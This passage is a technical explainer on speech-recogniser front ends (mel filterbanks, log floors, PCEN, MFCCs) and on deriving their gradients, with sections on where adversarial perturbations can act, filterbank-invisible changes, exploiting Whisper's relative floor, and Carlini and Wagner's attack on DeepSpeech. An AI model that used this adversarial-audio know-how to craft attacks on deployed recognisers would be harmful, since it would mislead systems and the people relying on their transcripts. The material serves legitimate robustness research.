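
$$f = 700\left(10^{\,\mathrm{mel}/2595} - 1\right)$$

It is close to a straight line well below 700 Hz and close to a logarithm well above. Ellis (2008), in *Origin of the Mel frequency scale equation?*, traces it to a 1987 textbook by Douglas O'Shaughnessy and to HTK, a speech recognition toolkit from Cambridge, after which programmers usually name it. The other widespread version comes from Malcolm Slaney's Auditory Toolbox for MATLAB. It is exactly linear up to 1,000 Hz and exactly logarithmic from there:

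$$\mathrm{mel}_S(f) = \begin{cases} 3f/200 & f < 1000 \\[4pt] 15 + 27\,\dfrac{\ln(f/1000)}{\ln 6.4} & f \ge 1000 \end{cases}$$

Slaney's units are larger, with 1,000 Hz at 15 instead of 1,000. Above that point, each unit raises the frequency by about 7%.

Umesh, Cohen and Nelson (1999), in *Fitting the Mel scale*, found no evidence in the listening data of separate linear and logarithmic regions. The simple fraction $f/(af+b)$ fitted better than a line in the lower region or a logarithm in the upper one, and many other equations also fitted. Beauchamp (2009), in *Frequency to Mel Formula*, points out that Umesh and colleagues had to read their data points off the printed graph from 1940. Very fine comparisons between formulas would therefore mean little.

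The choice is therefore mostly a software convention. librosa uses Slaney's version by default, with the HTK formula as an option. Whisper also uses Slaney's version. A copy of its code on Hugging Face shows that its developers made the 80-band matrix with librosa's default settings and saved it to a file. PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.melscale_fbanks* defaults to the HTK formula. The speech toolkit Kaldi uses $1127\ln(1+f/700)$, which is the HTK formula with a natural logarithm. A trained network needs the version it was trained on, because the other would shift every band.

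### Building the filters

The construction has four steps. The numbers are for 80 filters from 0 to 8,000 Hz under the HTK formula.

1. Convert the two end frequencies to mels, which gives 0 and 2,840, and place 82 equally spaced points between them, including the ends. The points are about 35.06 mels apart.
2. Convert the points back to hertz and call them $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_{81}$. The first few are 0, 22.1, 44.9 and 68.5 Hz, and the last three are 7,475, 7,734 and 8,000 Hz.
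3. Draw a triangle for each band $i$ that rises from 0 at $f_{i-1}$ to 1 at $f_i$ and falls back to 0 at $f_{i+1}$. Each triangle starts at the peak of the one before it.
4. Read off the height of each triangle at every Fourier bin. Some software then divides by the triangle's area.

Bin $k$ lies at $40k$ Hz, so before any normalisation its weight in band $i$ is

$$M_{ik} = \max\!\left(0,\ \min\!\left(\frac{40k - f_{i-1}}{f_i - f_{i-1}},\ \frac{f_{i+1} - 40k}{f_{i+1} - f_i}\right)\right)$$

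The bands get wider as follows.

| Band | Lower edge (Hz) | Peak (Hz) | Upper edge (Hz) | Width (Hz) | Bins inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22 | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| 20 | 564 | 604 | 645 | 81 | 2 |
| 40 | 1,655 | 1,730 | 1,806 | 151 | 4 |
| 60 | 3,688 | 3,827 | 3,970 | 282 | 7 |
| 80 | 7,475 | 7,734 | 8,000 | 525 | 13 |

With Slaney's formula, as in Whisper, the lowest bands are wider, at 74 Hz, and the top one is 591 Hz wide.

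Kaldi defines its triangles on the mel axis, so their sides are slightly curved in hertz. With 80 bands, the curvature changes each weight by at most about 0.004.

A filter narrower than 40 Hz can fall between two bins and be empty. This happens with 128 bands, the HTK formula and 400-sample frames. The first filter then runs from 0 to 28 Hz and the fourth from 42 to 72 Hz, and neither has a bin inside it. An empty band has the same value for every recording and passes no gradient back. librosa warns about most empty filters, while Kaldi stops with an error. Slaney's formula avoids the problem at 128 bands because its narrowest filters are 47 Hz wide.

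Without normalisation, a wide triangle collects more power than a narrow one from the same flat spectrum. Area normalisation, which librosa applies by default and PyTorch's function doesn't, multiplies each triangle by $2/(f_{i+1} - f_{i-1})$, so that all of them have an area of 1. In Whisper's matrix this makes the lowest triangles about eight times as tall as the highest. The logarithm that follows turns each band's factor into a constant offset. The factor then cancels out of the gradient, because a band with half the weights has half the energy, and the logarithm's derivative is twice as large. (The cancellation fails for a band so quiet that a floor under the logarithm takes over.)

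### The matrix and its transpose

The weights form a matrix $M$ with 80 rows and 201 columns. If $P_m$ is the column of 201 powers for frame $m$, the 80 band energies are

$$E_m = M P_m$$

Only 392 of the matrix's 16,080 entries are above zero, because almost every bin lies under exactly two triangles. The same matrix applies to every frame, so software handles a whole recording in one multiplication. PyTorch's function returns the transposed matrix, with 201 rows, and multiplies by it from the right.

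Because the step is linear, its Jacobian is $M$, whatever the sound. Let $u_m[i]$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the energy of band $i$ in frame $m$. The backward pass multiplies by the transpose:

$$v_m[k] = \sum_{i=1}^{80} M_{ik}\,u_m[i]$$

The squared-magnitude step multiplies the recording's STFT by this $v_m[k]$, apart from a factor of 2. Each bin under a triangle receives that band's gradient, scaled by the triangle's weight at that bin, and a bin under two triangles receives the sum of the two scaled gradients.

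For example, suppose the gradient is 2 for band 79 and −1 for band 80. The bin at 7,600 Hz has a weight of 0.517 in the first and 0.483 in the second, so its gradient is $2 \times 0.517 - 0.483 = 0.55$. Between two neighbouring peaks, the two weights of every bin add up to 1, one falling while the other rises. The gradient therefore runs in a straight line from one peak to the next, here from 2 at 7,475 Hz to −1 at 7,734 Hz. Plotted over all 201 bins, it consists of straight segments joined at the mel points. (With area normalisation, the segments join rescaled values of $u$.)

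### Changes the filterbank cannot see

Since 80 sums cannot determine 201 powers, many different power spectra produce the same band energies. If $Md = 0$, adding $d$ to the power spectrum changes neither the model's input nor the loss, however large $d$ is, provided that no power falls below zero.

One such change uses three evenly spaced bins between the same two adjacent mel points, such as 7,560, 7,600 and 7,640 Hz. It adds one unit of power to each outer bin and removes two units from the middle one. The weights change linearly between the two points, so the middle bin's weight is the average of the outer bins' weights, and both band sums stay the same. In general, a change confined to one such gap leaves the band sums unchanged if it preserves the total power and the power-weighted average frequency. Under the HTK formula, every gap above about 3,100 Hz contains at least three bins.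 The example also works with Whisper's matrix, where these three bins again share a gap. Area normalisation doesn't affect the result because it only rescales the sums.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition*, use a standard result from linear algebra to separate what the filterbank keeps from what it loses. They apply it to magnitudes, but it holds equally for powers:

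$$P = M^{\dagger}M P + (I - M^{\dagger}M)\,P$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $M^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix of this shape. It satisfies $MM^\dagger M = M$. The first term can be computed from the band energies $MP$ alone. Multiplying the second term by $M$ gives $MP - MM^\dagger MP = 0$, so it contributes nothing to any band, and networks that turn mel spectrograms back into audio have to estimate it. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition*, use the pseudo-inverses of different filterbanks to make one such network work with all of them. *High-Fidelity Binarized Neural Vocoder* (2026) uses the split to reduce how much a heavily compressed network has to estimate.

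Under the HTK formula, 125 independent changes to the 201 Fourier bins are invisible in the 80 mel bands. There would be 121 (201 minus 80) if no band were redundant, but four are, because the lowest bands are closer together than the Fourier bins. Bands 1 and 2, for instance, both contain only the 40 Hz bin, so one is always a fixed multiple of the other. Whisper's matrix has one redundant band, and therefore 122 invisible changes.

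Most of the spectral changes that don't affect the mel bands are at high frequencies. Under the HTK formula, the mel points are less than 40 Hz apart up to about 565 Hz, and in that region the bands determine the power of every bin except the one at 0 Hz. The upper half of the spectrum, from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz, has about 100 bins but only 19 band peaks, and it accounts for roughly two-thirds of these changes.

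Chauhan and Pundhir (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations*, argue that the mel scale puts speakers of tonal languages such as Vietnamese at a disadvantage, because pitch between 200 and 500 Hz distinguishes words in these languages. With 40 filters, the bands near 200 Hz are about 59 Hz apart, while listeners can detect a difference of about 2 Hz. But the spectrum of a 25 ms frame has bins 40 Hz apart before the mel filters are applied, so the filterbank causes only part of the coarseness. With 80 bands, it causes hardly any of it at these frequencies.

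Their headline result, an error rate of 31.2% for tonal languages against 18.7% for the others, is also hard to interpret because it counts wrong characters for the first group and wrong words for the second. A comparison within each group is more informative. Replacing the 40 mel filters with 32 filters spaced according to measurements of the ear's own frequency resolution cut the error rate to 26.4% for tonal languages and 17.8% for the others. Filter placement seems to matter when there are few filters and the network is small (5 million parameters). The experiment does not show whether the same holds for large models with 80 or 128 bands.

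### Where a perturbation can act

An attacker can influence the model only through the band sums. This hardly restricts the attacker at low frequencies, where the gradient can differ from one bin to the next, so a perturbation can strengthen one harmonic of a voice and weaken its neighbour. At higher frequencies, each straight segment of the gradient covers several bins. A perturbation that follows the gradient therefore raises or lowers the power over whole stretches of the spectrum, and detail finer than a band doesn't help the attacker.

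The same loss of detail lets an attacker who wants to raise the energy of band 80 by a given amount put the extra power in any of 13 bins or spread it over several. Power counts almost fully near the triangle's peak and very little near its edges. The bin that needs the least extra power may not be the one where the change is hardest to hear, so an attacker who cares about listeners can use more power in a less audible bin.

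When the 201 powers of a frame change by independent random amounts of the same typical size, on average 125/201, or 62%, of the squared change lies in directions that the filterbank maps to zero under the HTK formula. A change to the powers that follows the gradient has no component in those directions, because $v_m = M^\top u_m$ is orthogonal to every $d$ with $Md = 0$. In practice, an attacker cannot set the powers one by one, because they edit the waveform, the Hann window spreads each tone over several bins, and neighbouring frames share samples.

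The filters also largely exclude frequencies outside their range. Slaney's original 40 filters covered 133 to 6,854 Hz, according to the documentation in Hugging Face's audio code, so a recogniser built on them would barely react to a tone at 7,500 Hz. Whisper's filters cover 0 to 8,000 Hz but give zero weight to the bins at 0 and 8,000 Hz. A constant offset added to every sample still affects the output, because the Hann window spreads some of it into the bin at 40 Hz, which receives a quarter as much power as the bin at 0 Hz.

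## Log compression, floors and scaling

The filterbank's output is still proportional to power, so a loud vowel and the faint hiss after it can differ by several orders of magnitude. *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-End for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (Meng, Sethu and colleagues, 2025) plots the band energies of one noisy recording, which span about 56 dB, a factor of 400,000. The last step of the front end takes the logarithm of each energy, which turns these ratios into differences.

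### Why front ends compress the energies

Engineers have long used logarithms and power laws to represent audio, partly because perceived loudness grows more slowly than physical intensity, as Park, Yi and Kim explain in *Rethinking Magnitude Compression in Spectral Losses for DDSP Parameter Estimation* (2026).

The logarithm also helps numerically. *A Comparison of Audio Signal Preprocessing Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares the values of mel spectrograms with and without a logarithm, after shifting and scaling both to the same mean and variance. The logarithmic values form a rough bell curve with no extremes, while nearly all the non-logarithmic values fall within a very narrow range and a few lie far outside it. A network therefore needs more numerical precision to distinguish the quiet values when no logarithm is applied. In the paper's experiments, networks trained to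 label music always did better with the logarithm.

### Variants of the logarithm

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every front end needs protection against empty bands. Wang, Getreuer and colleagues (2016), in *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, distinguish a stabilised logarithm, $\log(E + \varepsilon)$, from a clipped one, $\log(\max(E, \varepsilon))$, where $E$ is the energy of one band in one frame. They object that the choice of $\varepsilon$ is ad hoc in both and may affect different recordings differently.

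Some software uses the more general form $\log(\alpha E + \beta)$. *Training neural audio classifiers with few data* (2018) gives two common pairs of settings, $(1, \varepsilon)$ and $(10000, 1)$. They differ less than they appear to, because

$$\log(\alpha E + \beta) = \log\alpha + \log\!\left(E + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)$$

The second pair is therefore a stabilised logarithm with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, plus a constant. The same paper found no benefit from learning the compression together with the rest of the network and went back to a fixed logarithm.

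The effect of $\varepsilon$ depends on the scale of the samples. PyTorch's *Source code for torchaudio.compliance.kaldi*, which imitates the Kaldi toolkit, defines a constant of about $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, the rounding precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1. If the samples are 16-bit integers instead of fractions between −1 and 1, all energies are about a billion times larger, and the same constant is far less likely to affect the result.

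The decibel version multiplies the base-10 logarithm by 10 and usually limits the range. By default, librosa raises energies below $10^{-10}$ to that value, converts to decibels, and then raises any value more than 80 dB below the peak to 80 dB below it, so the output at one moment depends on the loudest moment elsewhere in the clip. The documentation of PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.amplitude_to_DB* warns that a clip cut into snippets may therefore give different values from the whole clip.

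### Whisper's version, line by line

Whisper uses the same two limits on a different scale.

1. Raise every energy below $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-10}$.
2. Take the base-10 logarithm and call the result $\ell$. The lowest possible value is −10.
3. Find the largest value in the whole array, $\ell_{\max}$, and raise everything below $\ell_{\max} - 8$ to that level.
4. Add 4 and divide by 4.

Eight units of $\ell$ are 80 dB, so the third step applies the same cap as librosa. The final output is the decibel value divided by 40, plus 1. For a recording whose loudest cell has an energy of 10, the steps give the following values.

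| Energy | $\ell$ after the first floor | After the relative floor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| $10^{-2}$ | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| $10^{-6}$ | −6 | −6 | −0.5 |
| $10^{-9}$ | −9 | −7 | −0.75 |
| 0 | −10 | −7 | −0.75 |

The output range can be 2 wide, since 8 divided by 4 is 2, and its position depends on the loudest cell. The documentation site Mintlify instead gives the range as approximately 0 to 1.

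Whisper does not correct for volume. Doubling the amplitude of a recording quadruples every energy, which adds 0.602 to every $\ell$ and 0.15 to every output, except where the absolute floor of $10^{-10}$ applies. Wang and colleagues criticize the logarithm for this, because the same word spoken closer to the microphone produces different numbers. They also object that much of the logarithm's output range covers silence and near-silence, probably the least informative part of the signal.

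### The gradient is one over the energy

Let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to one log-mel value. The derivative of $\ln E$ is $1/E$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the energy is

$$u = \frac{g}{E}$$

This is the $u$ that the filterbank's backward pass takes as input. Whisper's base-10 logarithm and division by 4 change only the constant, giving $u = g/(4\ln 10 \cdot E)$, or about $0.109\,g/E$.

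Taking the logarithm makes quiet bands far more sensitive than loud ones to small changes in energy. The derivative of the logarithm is 100 for a band with energy $10^{-2}$ and 1,000,000 for a band with energy $10^{-6}$, so the same tiny amount of added power has 10,000 times the effect in the quiet band.

A perturbation is added to the waveform, however, so amplitude is a fairer unit than energy. If $a$ is the square root of the energy, the log energy is $\ln a^2 = 2\ln a$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $2/a$. The two bands have amplitudes of 0.1 and 0.001, so the derivatives are 20 and 2,000, a ratio of 100.

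If an attacker adds an oscillation of amplitude 0.0005 to each band, in phase with the existing signal, the loud band goes from 0.1 to 0.1005, a rise of 0.04 dB. The quiet band goes from 0.001 to 0.0015, a rise of 3.5 dB. The quiet band's rise in decibels is about 81 times the loud band's. This is less than the 100-fold ratio between their original amplitudes because the logarithm flattens as the quiet band gets louder.

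How much influence the quiet bands should have depends on what they contain. Park and colleagues fitted three sound generators to target sounds by backpropagating the difference between spectrograms, using either plain magnitudes or their logarithms. With plain magnitudes, the error in the recovered settings was 0.036 for a simulated plate reverb and 0.0072 for a synthesiser, against 0.218 and 0.0157 with logarithms. Logarithms did better on the third system, which the researchers chose because its useful information lay in the quiet parts of the spectrum, with an error of 0.0049 against 0.0108. In the first two systems, including the quietest bins made the logarithmic loss a less reliable guide to which of two candidate settings was closer to the target.

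These are losses for fitting synthesisers, not inputs to a speech recogniser. A recogniser can learn to ignore uninformative cells, in which case a small $g$ offsets the large $1/E$. But the experiments show that a large gradient in a quiet cell may not point in a useful direction.

### What each floor does to the gradient

The derivative of the stabilised logarithm is $1/(E + \varepsilon)$, which is never zero and never exceeds $1/\varepsilon$. *SAME* (Parker, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a network that compresses and reconstructs music, describes the curve as nearly a straight line when $E$ is far below $\varepsilon$ and a logarithm when $E$ is far above it.

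With respect to amplitude, the derivative is

$$\frac{d}{da}\ln(a^2 + \varepsilon) = \frac{2a}{a^2 + \varepsilon}$$

As the sound gets quieter, the derivative grows until $a = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where it reaches $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and then shrinks towards zero. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, it peaks at 100,000 at an amplitude of $10^{-5}$ and falls to about 2,000 at $10^{-7}$. The gradient is still nonzero for $0 < a^2 < \varepsilon$, so an attack can still use it to choose which direction to change the input.

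According to Parker and colleagues, the quietest bins often contain little more than leakage from louder ones, and with a very small $\varepsilon$ such as $10^{-8}$, their enormous gradients let that leakage dominate the loss. The usual remedy, $\varepsilon = 1$, suppresses the leakage but puts the bend in the log curve at a level unrelated to the recording. Parker and colleagues instead use $\log(X/\sigma + 1)$, where $X$ is a magnitude and $\sigma$ measures the spread of the magnitudes in the two spectrograms being compared. They treat $\sigma$ as a constant in the backward pass.

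The derivative of a clipped logarithm is $1/E$ above the floor and exactly zero below it. A large enough perturbation would lift a cell below the floor over it and change the model's input, but the gradient does not reflect this.

Whisper's relative floor is different again, because the floor itself depends on the input. A floored cell has the value $\ell_{\max} - 8$. Changing its own energy slightly has no effect, but changing the loudest cell moves it one for one. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output $i$, the chain rule gives

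$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_{\max}} = \frac14\Bigl(g_{\max} + \sum_{i\ \text{floored}} g_i\Bigr)$$

The loudest cell receives its own gradient plus that of every floored cell in the recording. Whisper takes its maximum over the whole array. If several cells tie for that maximum, PyTorch splits the maximum's gradient evenly among them, according to the documentation of *torch.amax*.

For a two-second command, padding fills about 2,800 of Whisper's 3,000 columns, or roughly 224,000 cells. Raising the energy of the loudest cell by 1% raises the value of each padding cell by about 0.001. The combined effect on the loss could be large if the network's gradients for those cells mostly have the same sign, but small if the gradients largely cancel out.

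Larger changes shift the padding and can also erase quiet sounds. Adding a click with an energy of 1,000 to the recording in the table raises the floor from −7 to −5 and moves silent cells from −0.75 to −0.25. The cell with an energy of $10^{-6}$ also ends up at −0.25, so it can no longer be distinguished from silence, even if the click is twenty seconds away.

Mistral's Voxtral Realtime does not have this long-range link. Hugging Face's *VoxtralRealtime* (2026) documents a fixed maximum of 1.5 in the model's feature extractor. The developer acceldium explains in *Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602_GGUF* that the floor is therefore always $1.5 - 8 = -6.5$, and that the other lines are the same as Whisper's. Silence always comes out as −0.625, and the gradient of a floored cell disappears instead of moving to the loudest cell. A model that transcribes speech as it arrives can't know how loud the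 rest of the recording will be, so it could hardly use the whole recording's maximum.

### Silence and digital zeros

Digital zeros are samples that are exactly 0. They come from padding, audio editing and noise suppression, but rarely from a microphone, which almost always picks up some noise. Even the error from rounding a sound to 16 bits gives a typical band energy of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ with Whisper's filters, slightly above the absolute floor. The first line of Whisper's code therefore mainly affects digital zeros, and in ordinary recordings it is usually the relative floor that raises quiet cells. The relative floor applies only if the loudest cell has an energy above $10^{-2}$, since otherwise $\ell_{\max} - 8$ is no higher than −10.

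Digital silence comes out as −0.75 in the example above, but when the whole input is digital silence, every $\ell$ is −10 and every output is −1.5. The value the network receives for silence can therefore depend on what else the recording contains.

A frame of exact zeros gives a zero waveform gradient whichever floor is used, because the derivative of the squared magnitude is zero there and multiplies the logarithm's derivative, even the $1/\varepsilon$ of a stabilised logarithm. Without a floor, the gradient is NaN. In near-silent frames, a stabilised logarithm passes a gradient back, but a hard floor blocks it.

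A sample that lies only in silent frames has a gradient of zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the fast gradient sign method does not change it. The model may still be sensitive to changes there. If the loudest cell has an energy of 10, randomly adding or subtracting 6 at each sample on the 16-bit scale is enough to lift typical silent cells above Whisper's relative floor. The earlier example allowed perturbations of up to 100. An attack that starts from a random point within that limit, as projected gradient descent often does, lifts the silent cells above the floor and gets gradients from them at the first step.

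Dithering, which adds a little random noise to the audio before the front end, has a similar effect. The commit message in SemanticDiff's *Add dithering to the `Speech2TextFeatureExtractor` API* describes it as an option modelled on Kaldi. The contributor also added the option to Hugging Face's feature extractor for Whisper. Unless the user fixes the random seed, two runs on the same file give slightly different features. Dither removes exact zeros, but with Whisper it restores the gradient only if it is loud enough to exceed the relative floor.

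### From log-mel values to MFCCs

Older speech recognisers applied one more step. Neighbouring log-mel values tend to rise and fall together, and a cosine transform turns them into a shorter list of numbers that overlap less in what they describe. These are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). For $B$ bands with log energies $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_B$ in one frame, coefficient $q$ is

$$c_q = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell_i \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi q\,(i - \tfrac12)}{B}\right)$$

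up to a scaling factor that varies between programs. Coefficient 0 is the sum of all the bands, which measures overall level. Coefficient 1 compares the lower half of the spectrum with the upper half, and higher coefficients measure finer and finer ripples. Doubling the volume adds the same constant to every $\ell_i$, and this changes only $c_0$, because each of the other cosines adds up to zero over the bands.

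Like the filterbank, the transform is a fixed matrix. If $h_q$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $c_q$, band $i$ receives

$$g_i = \sum_q h_q \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi q\,(i - \tfrac12)}{B}\right)$$

If a recogniser keeps all $B$ coefficients, the transform is invertible. Many recognisers kept only about the first 13. With 80 bands, 67 independent changes per frame then have no effect on the model's input, and the gradient across the bands becomes a sum of 13 smooth curves. An attacker gains nothing from raising one band and lowering its neighbour, but can still tilt or bend the spectrum as a whole. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes MFCCs as input, and they could still compute the gradient through the extra matrix.

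PyTorch's *Source code for torchaudio.transforms* still includes MFCCs alongside the mel spectrogram. MFCCs are also useful for comparing sounds. Park and colleagues used the distance between MFCCs to judge their fitted synthesisers because none of the competing losses was based on it.

### Cube root and other powers

A power law $E^\gamma$ with an exponent between 0 and 1 also compresses the range. Its derivative is $\gamma E^{\gamma - 1}$, which is $\tfrac13 E^{-2/3}$ for the cube root. The table compares the sensitivities of the bands with energies $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$.

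| Compression | Ratio per unit of power | Ratio per unit of amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| none, $E$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| square root, $E^{1/2}$ | 100 | 1 |
| cube root, $E^{1/3}$ | 464 | 4.6 |
| $E^{0.15}$ | 2,512 | 25 |
| logarithm | 10,000 | 100 |

Without compression, the loud band is 100 times more sensitive to added amplitude than the quiet band. The logarithm reverses this, making the quiet band 100 times more sensitive. The square root, which for a single bin is the plain magnitude, makes both bands equally sensitive, while the cube root makes the quiet band only mildly more sensitive.

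The row for $E^{0.15}$ corresponds to raising magnitudes to the power 0.3, which *A consolidated view of loss functions for supervised deep learning-based speech enhancement* (2020) describes as a common choice for networks that remove noise from speech. According to the paper, the logarithm's drawback is that it produces large errors in low-energy bins, which matter less to listeners.

Power laws still have an infinite derivative at zero for any exponent below 1. *A Deep Learning Loss Function based on Auditory Power Compression* (2021) examines a loudness formula from PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.27. The gradient is then roughly proportional to the energy raised to the power −0.77, and according to the paper, the resulting differences in gradient between bands can unbalance training. Like the stabilised logarithm, the paper's version adds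 a small constant to the energy before applying the exponent.

### Per-channel energy normalisation

Wang and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a formula that adjusts to the recent level of each band. They call it per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN):

$$\mathrm{PCEN}_t = \left(\frac{E_t}{(\varepsilon + M_t)^\alpha} + \delta\right)^{r} - \delta^{r}, \qquad M_t = (1-s)\,M_{t-1} + s\,E_t$$

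Here $t$ is the frame and $M_t$ is a running average of the band's energy. They used $s = 0.025$, which averages over about 40 frames (0.4 seconds), with $\alpha = 0.98$, $\delta = 2$, $r = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. Dividing by the average works like an automatic volume control. If a steady sound doubles in amplitude, the fraction eventually changes by about 3%, because the numerator and the average both quadruple. In a test on recordings made in a car, the miss rate for the phrase "Ok Google" was about 14 percentage points lower with PCEN than with log-mel features, at one false alarm every ten hours.

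With the average held fixed, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{PCEN}_t}{\partial E_t} = \frac{r}{(\varepsilon + M_t)^{\alpha}}\left(\frac{E_t}{(\varepsilon + M_t)^{\alpha}} + \delta\right)^{r-1}$$

The offset $\delta$ keeps the derivative finite even when $E_t$ is 0. The derivative depends mostly on the band's recent average energy and much less on its current energy. If the average is $10^{-2}$, the derivative is about 27 when the current energy is also $10^{-2}$, and about 32 when the current energy has just dropped to $10^{-6}$. Over the same drop, the logarithm's derivative would rise from 100 to 1,000,000. The output is still very sensitive to a band that has been quiet for a long time, though, because the band's average is small too.

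The average also depends on the input, which adds a second path for the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{PCEN}_t}{\partial M_t} = -\frac{\alpha\, r\, E_t}{(\varepsilon + M_t)^{\alpha+1}}\left(\frac{E_t}{(\varepsilon + M_t)^{\alpha}} + \delta\right)^{r-1}$$

The minus sign means that extra energy in one frame lowers the output of the frames after it, and this effect fades over roughly 0.4 seconds. An attacker can therefore reduce the model's input at a given moment by adding sound just before it.

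All of these operations are differentiable, so training can adjust the parameters as well. Meng and colleagues found that the learned values of $s$ and $\delta$ changed little across four sound classification tasks. They fixed the first, dropped the second and kept

$$\frac{E_t^{\gamma}}{(M_t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}$$

with starting values of 0.5 for $\gamma$ and 0.48 for $\alpha$. On clean audio, accuracy was about the same as with all four parameters. Without $\delta$, however, the derivative with respect to $E_t$ is again infinite at zero energy. Their final design uses a small recurrent network to choose $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ anew for each frame from the current energies and the previous output, which raised accuracy in recognising emotions from 52.0% to 59.3%. To attack a model with this front end, the backward pass has to go through the recurrent network too.

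## The gradient of the whole pipeline, and where software breaks it

Every step of the front end now has a forward and a backward calculation. Chaining the backward ones gives the derivative of the loss with respect to any sample of the recording.

### One formula from the loss to a sample

Let $g_m[i]$ be the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the log-mel value of band $i$ in frame $m$. The network's own backward pass supplies these numbers. With a natural logarithm, and with every cell above the floor, the derivative for sample $t$ of the padded waveform is

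$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x[t]} = \sum_m w[t-mH]\;\mathrm{Re}\sum_{k=0}^{200} 2\,X_m[k]\left(\sum_{i=1}^{80} M_{ik}\,\frac{g_m[i]}{E_m[i]}\right) e^{\,j2\pi k(t-mH)/N}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Dividing by $E_m[i]$ takes the gradient back through the logarithm, and the sum over $i$ spreads it from the 80 bands to the 201 bins. Multiplying by $2X_m[k]$ brings in the recording's amplitude and phase at each bin. The sum over $k$ turns the bins back into 400 samples, and the outer sum applies the window and adds up the two or three frames that contain sample $t$.

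For each frame, the backward pass requires one inverse FFT and one multiplication by a small matrix, so it takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

For Whisper, the fraction $g/E$ becomes $0.109\,g/E$, or zero for a cell below either floor, and the $g$ of every cell at the relative floor is added to the loudest cell's $g$. For a recogniser that reads MFCCs, the backward pass through the pipeline starts with the transposed cosine transform.

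The formula also implies that halving the waveform doubles the gradient for the same $g$, because every $X$ is halved and every $E$ is quartered. A perturbation half as large then has the same predicted effect, which is a good reason to measure perturbations relative to the recording, as the SNR does.

### A frame of four samples

A frame short enough to work out by hand makes all of this concrete. Take the samples (3, 2, 0, −1), with no window and no overlap. The DFT of four samples has three distinct bins:

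$$X[0] = 3+2+0-1 = 4, \qquad X[1] = 3-3j, \qquad X[2] = 3-2+0+1 = 2$$

The powers are 16, 18 and 4. Two overlapping bands share the middle bin equally, so

$$E[1] = P[0] + \tfrac12 P[1] = 25, \qquad E[2] = \tfrac12 P[1] + P[2] = 13$$

Suppose the loss is $\ln E[2]$. The backward pass starts at the end of the pipeline and fills in the right-hand column of this table from top to bottom.

| Quantity | Forward value | Derivative of $\ln E[2]$ |
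|---|---|---|
| Band energies | 25, 13 | 0, 1/13 |
| Powers | 16, 18, 4 | 0, 1/26, 1/13 |
| DFT values | 4, 3 − 3j, 2 | 0, (3 − 3j)/13, 4/13 |
| Samples | 3, 2, 0, −1 | 7/13, −1/13, 1/13, −7/13 |

The last row is the real part of the inverse transform. For the second sample, the middle bin contributes the real part of $(3-3j)\,j$, which is 3, and the top bin contributes −4. Their sum is −1, and multiplying by the common factor of 1/13 gives −1/13.

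A sign step of 0.01 moves the samples to (3.01, 1.99, 0.01, −1.01). The predicted rise in $\ln E[2]$ is 0.01 times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, or 0.01 × 16/13 = 0.0123. Recomputing the pipeline gives powers of 16, 18 and 4.1616, so $E[2]$ is now 13.1616 and its logarithm has risen by 0.0124.

$E[1]$ is still exactly 25. The step alternates between plus and minus, the fastest oscillation four samples can hold, so it adds only to the top bin. The gradient also contains some of the middle bin's frequency, which taking the sign removes in this example. A step along the gradient itself, scaled to the same total energy, would raise $\ln E[2]$ by 0.0154, more than the sign step does, and would raise $E[1]$ to 25.07. But it would change the first and last samples by 0.014, which exceeds the limit of 0.01 per sample.

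A real loss depends on many bands. The gradient of $\ln E[1]$ is (11, 11, 5, 5)/25. If the attacker wants to raise the upper band and lower the lower one, the loss is $\ln E[2] - \ln E[1]$ and its gradient is about (0.10, −0.52, −0.12, −0.74). The attacker now has to lower the third sample instead of raising it. For a sign step of 0.01, the predicted rise in the loss is 0.0148 and the actual rise is 0.0147.

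These predictions are accurate because the steps are small. If the attacker instead tries to lower $E[2]$ with a step of 0.5 against the gradient's signs, the top bin drops to zero and $\ln E[2]$ falls by 0.37, not the predicted 0.62. With a step of 1, the predicted fall is 1.23, but the samples become (2, 3, −1, 0). This flips the sign of the oscillation without weakening it, so $E[2]$ is back at 13.

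Carlini and Wagner saw a similar failure in DeepSpeech, a full speech recognition system. Near the original recording, moving in the direction of the gradient's sign reduced the loss faster than moving straight towards an adversarial example they had already found. But the improvement soon levelled off, and a single step never made DeepSpeech output the chosen phrase. They attribute this to the nonlinearity of the MFCC calculation and the many recurrent steps of the network after it. A single step could still make the transcript wrong when no particular phrase was required.

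### What "differentiable" means here

Each band energy is a sum of squared weighted sums of samples, so it is a quadratic polynomial in the samples and is differentiable everywhere. The plain logarithm is differentiable except at zero energy, and the stabilised logarithm is differentiable there too.

With a hard floor, the output has a kink wherever a cell's energy exactly equals the floor. Whisper's relative floor adds more kinks wherever two cells tie for the loudest. The waveforms that produce these kinks take up no volume in the space of all waveforms, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper, so a recording with arbitrary real-valued samples will practically never be one of them. Most neural networks have similar kinks and are still usable. PyTorch's documentation gives the ReLU, a very common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, as an example of a function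 that is not differentiable at one point.

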